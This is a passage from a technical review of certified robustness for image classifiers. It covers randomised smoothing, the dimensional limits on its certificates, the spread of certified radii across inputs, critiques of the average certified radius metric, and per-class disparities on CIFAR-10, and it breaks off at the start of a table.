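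With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius of 1, even if the network is perfect. With σ = 1, a radius of 1 is well below the maximum that can be certified, but the noise causes many misclassifications. Each experiment in the table uses one noise level for the whole test set, although some newer methods choose it separately for each input.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet image with 150,528 pixel values has a typical l2 length of 0.5·√150,528, or about 194, although its standard deviation in the direction of any one perturbation is only 0.5. Networks trained only on clean images usually misclassify images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with the same level of noise.

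Training on noise doesn't constrain the weights, so the base classifier can be as large as the available computing power allows. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with certified training based on a convex relaxation. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii when both methods used the same small architecture, and substantially more at every radius when its base classifier had 110 layers.

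Later training methods are designed to make the votes more consistent. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, and MACER trains the network to increase the certified radius directly. Consistency training penalises the base classifier when its predictions vary between noisy copies of the same image.

### Removing the noise before classification

A denoiser lets randomised smoothing use a classifier that was not trained on noisy inputs. Salman and co-authors introduced this approach, called denoised smoothing, in 2020. Carlini and co-authors later replaced the specially trained denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, a 2025 paper on varying the noise level, also builds its base classifiers this way.

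A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in images at many different noise levels. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe how smoothing uses it. The program selects the level that matches σ, predicts the noise and subtracts it in a single step. If the true noise is σε and the model predicts σε̂, the result is

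x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The classifier thus receives the original image plus a prediction error multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the distance between the original and denoised images grew with σ, both in l2 length and in a measure of visual similarity. A classifier trained on clean images may fail on these imperfect reconstructions. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for the noise that causes the most harmful reconstruction and train the classifier on that reconstruction. They report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

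Removing the noise in many small steps takes more computation, and errors can accumulate. Some multi-step methods also add fresh randomness at each step, which makes the votes less consistent. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, a 2025 study, counteracts this by denoising each noisy copy several times and taking a majority vote. If there are two classes and each run is right 90% of the time, a vote of five runs is right 99.1% of the time, which increases the radius from 1.28σ to 2.38σ. But if most runs are wrong, voting makes an error more likely. Accordingly, going from one run to five in the study's ImageNet experiments raised certified accuracy but lowered natural accuracy.

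*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared noise training, consistency training and a diffusion denoiser on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 classifier for all three. For each radius, the table shows the better of the results at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
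| Training on noisy images | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% |
| Consistency training | 64.8% | 54.0% | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 66.8% | 46.2% | 31.2% | 24.4% |

These figures come from every hundredth test image, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Consistency training gives the best results at all the positive radii, while the denoiser does no better than training on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, however, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.4% to 57.8%. A denoiser's main advantage is that it can be combined with a much stronger pretrained classifier, which the ImageNet comparison doesn't do. The 2025 study of multi-step denoising, for example, uses a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

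Randomised smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do at larger l2 radii. At radius 1, the LipNeXt network with two billion parameters certifies 22.4% of images, compared with 42.2% for a much smaller smoothed network trained with consistency training. However, LipNeXt needs one run of the network per certificate, while smoothing needs 100,000 and leaves a small probability that the certificate is wrong.

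### Why l∞ perturbations are harder

The earlier conversion of l2 certificates to l∞ works for any lp norm with p of at least 2. A perturbation with lp norm r has an l2 norm of at most r·d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of pixel values. An l2 radius R therefore guarantees an lp radius of R/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is R/√d for l∞.

For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the l2 radius is 1.16 whatever the size of the image. The l∞ radius shrinks as images get larger, from about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, to 0.76/255 on ImageNet. Smoothing certifies over 60% of CIFAR-10 images at an l∞ radius of 2/255. Certifying the same l∞ radius on ImageNet requires an l2 radius of 3.04, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 3.

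For Gaussian noise, the loss from converting an l2 radius to an l∞ radius reflects a real vulnerability in some classifiers. One example is a classifier that compares the sum of all d pixel values with a threshold. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An adversary who changes every pixel by ε in the same direction moves the sum by εd. The smoothed prediction therefore flips when ε reaches σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, which is exactly the certified l∞ radius.

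Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, extend this argument to other kinds of noise. They assume that the noise is independent for each pixel value, with the same continuous, symmetric distribution of standard deviation σ. For a top class with probability p₁ of at least one half and a runner-up with probability p₂, they prove that no certificate based only on these probabilities can exceed the lp radius

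σ/(2√2·d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

For p above 2, this limit shrinks as d grows, at the same rate as the Gaussian certificate. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, no noise of this kind can certify an l∞ radius above about 16/255 on CIFAR-10 or 2.3/255 on ImageNet. These limits are three times the Gaussian radii, so a better noise distribution could at most triple the certified radius in this case.

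Some noise distributions certify much smaller radii. Uniform noise with σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 0.15/255 on CIFAR-10, even if the vote is unanimous. The shape of the noise doesn't seem to help the base classifier either. Kumar and colleagues found that, for a fixed σ, changing the shape made almost no difference to how often the classifier correctly labelled noisy CIFAR-10 images.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove a more general limit that holds for every noise distribution, even one that varies with the input. If the certificate uses only label probabilities, smoothing cannot achieve useful accuracy at lp radii above the order of min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)). For p above 2, this limit shrinks with d at the same rate as the bound of Kumar and colleagues, but its constant factor is not specified.

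The l1 norm shows no such decline with d, but the choice of noise matters a great deal. Yang, Duan and colleagues certified 25% of ImageNet images at an l1 radius of 4 using uniform noise, compared with 14% for an earlier method using Laplace noise. Additional training for stable predictions raised the uniform-noise result to 39%.

### When extra pixels don't reduce the radius

The l∞ radius shrinks as d grows only if σ stays fixed. An ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 7 × 7 = 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose we enlarged a CIFAR-10 image by turning each pixel into a 7-by-7 block. A classifier could average over each block, which would reduce the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 7, so it could tolerate a σ of 3.5 as well as it tolerated 0.5 on the small image. The l2 radius would be 7 times as large, and the l∞ radius would still be 5.3/255.

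Cohen and colleagues also point out that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise. But ImageNet photographs contain finer detail than enlarged CIFAR-10 images would, and distinguishing their 1,000 classes depends partly on that detail. Natural accuracy in the 2019 experiments fell to 44% at σ = 1, so it would probably be very low at σ = 3.5.

The same question of scale affects claims that smoothing also gets weaker with dimension under l2. Wu and co-authors proved a bound in 2021 that Xia and colleagues state for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. The certified l2 radius is less than

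(5/√d)·ρ,

where ρ is approximately the radius of the ball that contains a share p_A of the noise. This looks as if the certificate must shrink in proportion to 1/√d. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, however, ρ grows in proportion to √d and cancels the decline. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the bound is about 2.6 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on ImageNet, while the actual certificate is 1.16 on both. The bound falls as 1/√d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed, which means reducing σ as images get larger. Xia and colleagues make this choice when they plot the decline.

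### What a second noise level can reveal

The l∞ limits apply to certificates based only on label probabilities under the noise used for voting. These probabilities don't determine the shape of the decision boundary, so the certificate has to hold for the worst case, a flat boundary. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that the limits therefore come from the certification method rather than smoothing itself.

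When the base classifier's decision boundary is curved, the standard certificate can be much smaller than the true robust radius. Suppose the base classifier returns A for everything within an l2 distance of 28.54 from a CIFAR-10 image, and another class outside that ball. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7, and 99% of the noisy copies fall inside the ball. The standard certificate gives a radius of 1.16, but the smoothed prediction stays the same up to a distance of about 6.8. This is because, in 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation is almost perpendicular to most of the noise, so it lengthens the total displacement only slightly.

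Measuring the votes at a second noise level rules out the flat worst case that determined the standard radius. With σ = 0.52, most noisy copies fall outside this ball, and class A gets only 22% of the votes. With a flat boundary at distance 1.16, it would get 98.7%.

Ettedgui and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. The original noise still determines the prediction, so natural accuracy doesn't change. The other noise distributions are used only for the certificate. Each additional distribution reduces the number of classifiers consistent with the measurements, so if the probabilities are exact, adding one can improve the bound but never worsen it.

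They also looked for signs that such information would help on real networks. For noise spread uniformly over a ball, they prove that the standard certificate cannot be optimal if class A becomes more likely when the ball gets slightly larger. This was the case for nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images that networks trained by Yang, Duan and colleagues classified correctly. A better certificate therefore exists for these images, but the test does not measure how much larger the radius would be.

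With enough noise distributions, the method can approximate the best possible certificate as closely as desired, but the number of distributions in the proof grows exponentially with d, which rules out using the method on images. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce this number. For example, two distributions are enough if the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at a known point. Ettedgui and colleagues did not produce a practical implementation, because finding the worst classifier consistent with several measurements remains a difficult optimisation problem.

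Other methods use a limited amount of extra information. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) reviews one called double-sampling smoothing, which adds votes from a second, truncated noise distribution. It can certify l2 radii that grow in proportion to √d, which would cancel the factor lost in converting to l∞. The radii cannot grow this way for every base classifier, because the standard radius is already exact when the decision boundary is flat. The second set of samples also adds computation.

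Knowing a limit on how fast the base classifier's scores change can also tighten the certificate. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius from such a limit (Lipschitz continuity) and combines it with better confidence intervals. Such methods are less general than standard smoothing, because their certificates rely on properties that not every base classifier has.

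### Smoothing two halves of an image

Another approach is to smooth in fewer dimensions. Xia and colleagues split each two-by-two block of pixels along its diagonals, dividing the image into two sub-images with half the pixels each. A separate base classifier classifies noisy copies of each sub-image, and the prediction is the class with the highest total probability.

The certificate follows from the ordinary one. Let p and q be the probabilities of class A on the two sub-images, and suppose an adversary perturbs them by l2 lengths a and b. The ordinary proof shows that the probabilities remain at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − a/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − b/σ). Class A wins if they add up to more than 1, which holds as long as a + b is less than σ(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)). A perturbation of total length r has a + b of at most √2·r, so the certified radius is

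(σ/√2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)).

If p and q are equal, this is √2 times the ordinary radius for the same σ and probability. This constant factor doesn't change how the radius depends on d.

The two-part method may not bring a real gain, because each classifier sees only half the pixels. If the two sub-images are identical, an ordinary classifier can average the two noisy copies of each pixel, which reduces the noise from σ to σ/√2. With noise of σ, it then gets the same votes and certified radius as the two-part method does with noise of σ/√2. The measured improvements must therefore come from something else, perhaps from networks that don't average neighbouring pixels as well as they could.

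Xia and colleagues found improvements when they reduced the noise by a factor of about √2, from 0.25 to 0.18 and from 0.5 to 0.36. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 48.4% to 52.0% with noise training and from 54.0% to 58.4% with consistency training. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 42.4% to 50.2% with noise training and from 57.2% to 59.2% with consistency training.

The largest reported gains, 10.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on ImageNet, are for the diffusion denoiser, but the proof of these certificates has a gap. Xia and colleagues recombine the two noisy sub-images before denoising, so each classifier's vote can depend on perturbations to both, while the proof assumes it depends on perturbations to only one. They justify this by saying that an adversarial perturbation has little influence on the predicted noise, but they don't include a bound on that influence in the certificate.

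The comparison at radius 2 is also misleading. Splitting the image and using σ = 0.5 gives a certified accuracy of 21.0% on ImageNet with noise training, while ordinary smoothing scores zero. But sampling limits ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 to a certified radius of 1.9, so it could not have certified any image at radius 2. Cohen and colleagues reported 19% at radius 2 with ordinary smoothing in 2019.

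## Which inputs get a certificate?

Certified radii vary widely from image to image, even when the network and the method of proof stay the same. For example, smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies more than a quarter of ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 1.5, but about 43% get no correct certificate at any radius. The variation comes partly from the images, partly from the network, and partly from training methods that enlarge the radii of easy images and leave more of the hard ones without a certificate.

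### What sets the radius of one input

The distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example depends on how large the margin is and how fast it can fall nearby. A Lipschitz certificate uses the same constant L for every input, so its radius varies only with the margin. Bound-propagation methods analyze the network around each input, so their radii also depend on how close the neurons there are to switching on or off.

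The earlier network with two identical neurons, both computing ReLU(x + 1), isolates the effect of unstable neurons because its margin is 0.5 for every x. The Lipschitz bound gives every input a radius of 0.25. The triangle relaxation gives a radius of 1 at x = −1, where both neurons switch, 1.6 at x = 0 and 10.5 at x = 9. The relaxation's bound is exact until the perturbation is large enough to switch the neurons off, and soon after that its slack exceeds the margin.

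In randomised smoothing with a fixed σ, the radius depends only on p_A, the top class's share of the votes. With σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the radius from 0.13 to 0.64.

### The spread of radii within a test set

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured how much certified radii vary between images. They tested 12 fully connected ReLU networks, trained on MNIST in the ordinary way, on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out those that a network misclassified. For each image, they searched a grid of 200 l∞ radii, from 0.001 to 0.399, for the largest one at which a branch-and-bound verifier could prove robustness. Each image took an average of 3.5 hours of processor time. Timeouts and memory errors left the answer uncertain by more than one grid step for only 61 of the 2,301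 network-image pairs.

The average radius on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068, depending on the network, while the smallest radius ranged from 0.001 to 0.011. In one network, the average was more than 20 times the smallest. Which network is more robust can also depend on the radius. At 0.012, one network was robust on all of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%, but at 0.04 the figures were 49% and 66%.

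For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve and a few radii are much larger than the rest. Bosman and colleagues checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and proposed cumulative distributions. With at most 100 images per network, this test can easily miss a moderate departure from a log-normal distribution. The researchers suggest a link to the gradients of ordinary networks, which also tend to be nearly log-normal, but leave the explanation open.

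In an earlier study, *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed a normal distribution instead. They tested the radii of 100 correctly classified images on each of 34 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for normality. They report that 25 networks passed, although their table appears to list 12 failures, not nine. Because their verifier was incomplete, they tested lower bounds on the radii. On a small network where they could also compute the exact radii, the non-zero lower bounds were between 44% and 100% of the exact values. Looseness that varies this much between images can change the shape of a distribution, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

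Neither shape seems to hold generally. After adversarial training, most of the distributions that Bosman and colleagues measured on MNIST were no longer log-normal. In the fully connected MNIST networks, this training enlarged the radii across the whole range, not only for the least robust images. For most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier couldn't settle a single radius for about half or more of the images, so the shape of those distributions is unknown.

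### Whether the image or the network is responsible

If some images were inherently hard to classify robustly, they would have small radii in every network. Bosman and colleagues tested this by ranking the images by radius in each of the 12 MNIST networks and correlating the rankings. The correlation between two networks averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images. At 0.39, one network's ranking accounts for about 15% of the variation in another's. For one pair, the correlation on test images was 0.13. An image's radius therefore depends partly on the image, but much more on the network.

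Images that a network misclassifies tend to have small radii, so a slight change is enough to alter the wrong prediction. On all 34 networks in Liu and colleagues' study, the average radius was larger for correctly classified images, usually about two to four times as large. These averages come from only ten images per group, but a larger comparison on one convolutional MNIST network showed the same pattern. Rejecting images with radii below 0.01 on that network would exclude 75 of 100 misclassified images and only three of 100 correctly classified ones.

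This is indirect evidence that ambiguous or atypical images have small radii. A network is more likely to misclassify such images, but it can also misclassify a clear image that lies near its decision boundary.

An image's distance from other classes also limits its radius. In the MNIST training set, half the class separation is about 0.37, and the 12 networks' average radii are less than a fifth of that. Images near another class may still have smaller radii, but the distances between classes don't force the radii to be this small.

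### What an average radius leaves out

Papers on smoothing often reduce the distribution of certified radii to the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over a test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero. A classifier that certifies every input to a radius of 0.5 has an ACR of 0.5. A second classifier that certifies only a fifth of the inputs, each to a radius of 3, has a higher ACR of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The second is far worse against perturbations of up to 0.5, where it certifies 20% of inputs instead of all of them, but better against perturbations of length 1, where the first certifies none.

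In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop using ACR to evaluate smoothing. They reviewed 13 papers on general smoothing methods from 2020 to 2024. Ten of these customised the base classifier and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the ten based that claim on ACR alone, although their certified accuracy did not improve at some radii.

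Sun and colleagues prove that even a classifier that ignores its input can have an arbitrarily large ACR. Let it always predict the most common of K classes. It is right on at least 1/K of the inputs, and its noisy copies always agree. With n copies and an allowed failure probability α, each of these inputs gets the largest radius that sampling permits, so

ACR ≥ (σ/K)·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The right-hand side grows without limit as n increases. It exceeds any target M whenever n is larger than log α / log Φ(MK/σ).

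This growth is extremely slow. On CIFAR-10, where K = 10, the constant classifier has an ACR of about 0.38 with σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 copies. It would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies per image to match the best trained network in Sun and colleagues' comparison, which reaches 0.844 at this noise level. The theorem therefore doesn't matter in practice on CIFAR-10, but with two classes the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier on balanced two-class data with a classifier that has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every input. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the two classifiers' ACRs are as follows.

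| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies grows. With 100,000 copies, the formulas give about 1.90 for the constant classifier and 1.27 for the other, even though the constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs.

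### Why easy inputs count for more

The certified radius rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. With σ = 1 and the usual sampling, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Sun and colleagues point out that this adds as much to the ACR as raising another input's p_A from 0 to 0.76. An input adds nothing while its p_A is below one half. A small increase in p_A near 1 can add over 1,000 times as much as the same increase on a hard input.

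This comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors, which may be harder than a larger increase in the middle of the range. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that raising p_A is not necessarily easier for easy inputs. Besides, users of the certificate care about the radius, and p_A is only a step in computing it. The example of 0.5 and 0.6 shows the more serious fault, which is that a gain in radius on a few inputs can hide the loss of certificates on many others.

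### Whether training favours easy inputs

To examine whether training methods with a high ACR make this trade, Sun and colleagues compared ordinary noise training with several later methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. SmoothMix adjusts the smoothed classifier's confidence, and CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard inputs. The last row shows Sun and colleagues' own method, which deliberately concentrates on easy inputs.

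| Training method | ACR | Natural accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| Consistency training | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
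| Concentrating on easy inputs | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Every later method has a higher ACR than noise training but classifies fewer images correctly. These methods leave more images with a p_A near 0 and more with a p_A near 1. The same pattern appears at other noise levels and on ImageNet. These results compare whole distributions, so they don't show which images end up with a very low p_A.

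Sun and colleagues also measured how much easy inputs (p_A above one half) and hard inputs (p_A below it) affect the weight updates, using the average length of the loss gradient. For noise training, the gradient was 0.45 times as long for easy inputs as for hard ones. This ratio was between 0.78 and 1.00 for SmoothAdv, consistency training and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS. A higher ratio doesn't always mean a higher ACR, since consistency training has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR.

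### Reproducing the progress by neglecting hard inputs

If these methods raise ACR mainly by favouring easy inputs, a cruder way of favouring them should work too. Sun and colleagues made three changes to noise training:

- Partway through training, they discard every training image whose p_A is below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. On CIFAR-10, this leaves 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.
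- They show the network each remaining image more often the larger its estimated certified radius is.
- When the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, they search for noise of the same length that makes it fail and train on that instead. This gives the network something to learn from images it already classifies correctly under almost any noise.

On CIFAR-10, the method matched or exceeded the best earlier ACR at each noise level. Its lead over CAT-RS is within the variation between training runs at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, but is clear at σ = 1 (0.844 against 0.815). On ImageNet, where the reweighting was left out to save time, the method achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over noise training.

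At σ = 0.25, the search for harmful noise reduced natural accuracy more than discarding hard images did. Discarding alone raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 and reduced natural accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.2%, while the search raised ACR to 0.537 and reduced natural accuracy to 76.7%. At σ = 1, where the method discards far more images, discarding alone reduced natural accuracy by almost 5 percentage points.

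The experiment shows that a high ACR doesn't require robustness across the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues still say that the field has made real progress at large radii, and their results support this. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, and by this measure noise training keeps its advantage only at very small radii. The best noise-trained network certifies 66.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, 50.0% at radius 0.5 and 23.8% at radius 1, while the best CAT-RS network certifies 68.1%, 58.8% and 38.5%.

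### Reporting the distribution of p_A

ACR and certified accuracy both depend on how many noisy copies the certifier uses. So that comparisons hold across different numbers of copies, Sun and colleagues propose reporting the distribution of p_A, estimated from a large sample such as 100,000 copies per input. The distribution gives, for every p from 0.5 to 1, the share of test inputs whose p_A is at least p. One network is better than another at the same σ only if its share is larger at every p.

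Anyone can then work out the certified accuracy for a different sampling budget without running the network again. Suppose a device can process only 100 copies of each image, and the allowed failure probability is 1%. With σ = 1, certifying a radius of 0.5 then requires a p_A of about 0.81. Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reaches this on 31.6% of test images, so that is its expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 copies, it certifies 36.5% at the same radius.

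This stricter comparison often produces no winner. Noise training is best for p between 0.5 and about 0.65 at all three noise levels, and Sun and colleagues' network is best only at high values of p. At σ = 0.5, their network has the highest ACR but is the worst for p below 0.75. Some comparisons still have a clear winner, such as at σ = 0.5, where CAT-RS beats SmoothMix.

### Adapting the noise to each input

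A single noise level σ works poorly when some inputs are near the decision boundary and others are far from it. Too much noise may make the smoothed classifier misclassify an input near the boundary. An input far from the boundary could tolerate more noise, and if σ is small, sampling limits its certified radius. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) illustrate the potential gain from varying σ with a two-dimensional dataset in which one class fills a narrow sector of a circle. Varying σ around an average of 0.6, instead of fixing it at 0.6, corrected some errors near the boundary and gave larger certified radii far from it.

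The ordinary certificate is not valid for a classifier whose noise level σ depends on the input, because the proof assumes that the original and perturbed images receive the same noise. An adversary who perturbs the image also changes σ, and in high dimensions even a small change in σ can reverse the vote.

In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors with a given σ have about the same length, so a small change in σ can move most of them across a curved boundary. In the earlier example of a ball around a CIFAR-10 image, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.52 cut class A's share of the votes from 99% to 22% without moving the image. A certificate based only on p_A cannot rule out this base classifier, so it cannot cover any neighbouring point smoothed with σ = 0.52, however close it is.

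Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Let the input have noise σ₀ and a neighbouring point have smaller noise σ₁, and let N be the number of dimensions. If

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2·√(−log(1 − p_A)/N)),

then no certificate based on p_A can cover the neighbouring point. A slightly sharper version of the formula gives these minimum ratios.

| Dataset | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
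|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

With constant noise, a CIFAR-10 image with σ₀ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999 would get a radius of about 1.5. With varying noise, certifying even a radius of 1 requires every point within that distance to use a σ of at least 0.477. The actual restriction is tighter, because the table shows only when certification fails at distance zero, and points farther away need a σ even closer to σ₀.

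Images in higher dimensions are also farther apart, so σ has more room to change gradually between them. But they usually need a larger σ too, which tightens the limit on how fast it may change. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that, on balance, the relative difference in noise between two random test images must shrink in proportion to 1/√N. On a dataset like ImageNet, an easy image and a hard one must therefore receive almost the same noise, unless the certificate uses more information than p_A.

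Certificates can still be valid when the noise level σ varies with the input, as long as it varies slowly enough. Súkeník and colleagues derive such certificates by checking how σ could change at every distance from the input, and they tested one design on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It eased some of the problems of constant noise, but they think it needs further improvement. Sun and colleagues cite another sound approach from 2024 and also see room for improvement. They would like σ to become part of the method instead of a fixed setting.

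## Why do some classes get fewer certificates than others?

On CIFAR-10, cats and dogs get far fewer certificates than vehicles. Randomised smoothing, convex relaxations and attacks on adversarially trained networks all show a similar pattern, and ordinary networks already make the most errors on cats and dogs. The main cause therefore seems to be that some classes look alike. Robust training and smoothing noise then widen the gap.

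### Certified accuracy by class

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied randomised smoothing to CIFAR-10 and computed the certified error of each class. Cats and dogs had high error rates with and without a perturbation, while cars and ships had low ones.

*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the worst class falls behind, using 50 CIFAR-10 test images per class. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, and the last column is for the class that did worst at each setting.

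| Training | Noise σ | l2 radius | All classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0 | 32 |
| Noise training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.8 | 20 |
| Noise training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 41.4 | 14 |
| Noise training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4 | 2 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.25 | 63.4 | 36 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50.0 | 22 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 0.5 | 45.4 | 12 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 2 |

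Chance explains only a small part of the gap. Each class has 50 images, so a single image changes its certified accuracy by 2 points, and the lowest of ten such small samples is low partly by chance. But if every class had a true certified accuracy of 60%, the lowest of the ten would typically be about 49%, well above the 32% in the first row.

At σ = 0.5 and radius 1, SmoothAdv certifies almost 8 percentage points more of the images overall than noise training, but still only one of the 50 images in the worst class. This fits the earlier finding that such training methods favour easy inputs.

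The disparity also appears without smoothing. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) trained small networks with COAP, the convex relaxation method. On CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 2/255, they certified 64.4% of trucks but only 42.8% of dogs. On MNIST at radius 0.2, they certified 96.3% of zeros, 85.7% of twos and 77.7% of eights.

### Which classes are too similar

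A certificate fails if even one other class can't be ruled out, so Zhang and Evans also counted failures for each pair of classes. For 10.1% of the 4s in MNIST, they could not rule out that an allowed perturbation would change the network's classification to 9. The figure was 0.9% for changing a 0 to a 2 and 0.3% for changing a 1 to a 9. They note that failures seem to be more common between digits that look alike.

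On CIFAR-10, most certification failures for dogs probably involve other animals. Of the dog images, 57.2% lacked a certificate against at least one of the nine other classes. Among images from all six animal classes, only 16.7% lacked a certificate against at least one vehicle class. If that rate also holds for dogs, about 40% of dog images fail only against other animals.

Similar animal classes probably get fewer certificates because networks have trouble learning a robust boundary between them. It is less likely that no such boundary exists. The classes could overlap, which would lower their Bayes-error ceiling, but the measured distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far larger than 2/255.

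### What GF-Score measures

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared classes across 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under attack. Cats had the lowest score in 13 networks. Dogs had the lowest in the other four, where cats scored at most 0.015 higher. Cars had the highest score in ten networks, horses in five and trucks in two.

The score of a correctly classified image is

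√(π/2)·(confidence in the correct class − highest confidence in any other class),

where each confidence lies between 0 and 1. A misclassified image scores zero. The score of a class is the average over its images. Shah and colleagues treat an image's score as a certified lower bound on the l2 perturbation needed to change its prediction, a property they take from an earlier method called GREAT Score. They also prove that with 1,000 independent samples per class, all ten class averages are within 0.069 of their expected values with 95% confidence.

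A class average gives less information than a set of certificates, even if the bound on each image holds. Like the average certified radius, it can be high because some images have large bounds, even when others have none.

There is also reason to doubt the bound itself. Before computing the confidences, Shah and colleagues scale the network's outputs by a temperature. This changes no predictions, so it cannot change an image's distance from the nearest adversarial example. Yet lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised one ImageNet network's score from 0.545 to 0.800. As the temperature approaches zero, the softmax version of the score approaches 1.25 for every correctly classified image in any network, even one that tiny perturbations can fool. The factor √(π/2) would be right for a margin averaged over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, but not for an arbitrary network's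 confidence on a single image. The class scores are therefore better read as measures of confidence than as certificates.

Shah and colleagues also report that networks with higher overall scores have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. Whether these networks are more unequal depends on the measure of inequality. In the five CIFAR-10 networks with the lowest scores, all classes score low, so the gap cannot be very large. But the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, is higher for these five networks (0.19 to 0.33) than for the five with the highest scores (0.11 to 0.14).

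### Why robust training widens the gap

The clearest measurements of how training affects classes use attacks rather than certificates. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that accuracy differs between classes even when each has the same number of training images, and that adversarial training makes the differences larger. Xu and colleagues found the following error rates on CIFAR-10, with attacks at an l∞ radius of 8/255.

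| Class | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
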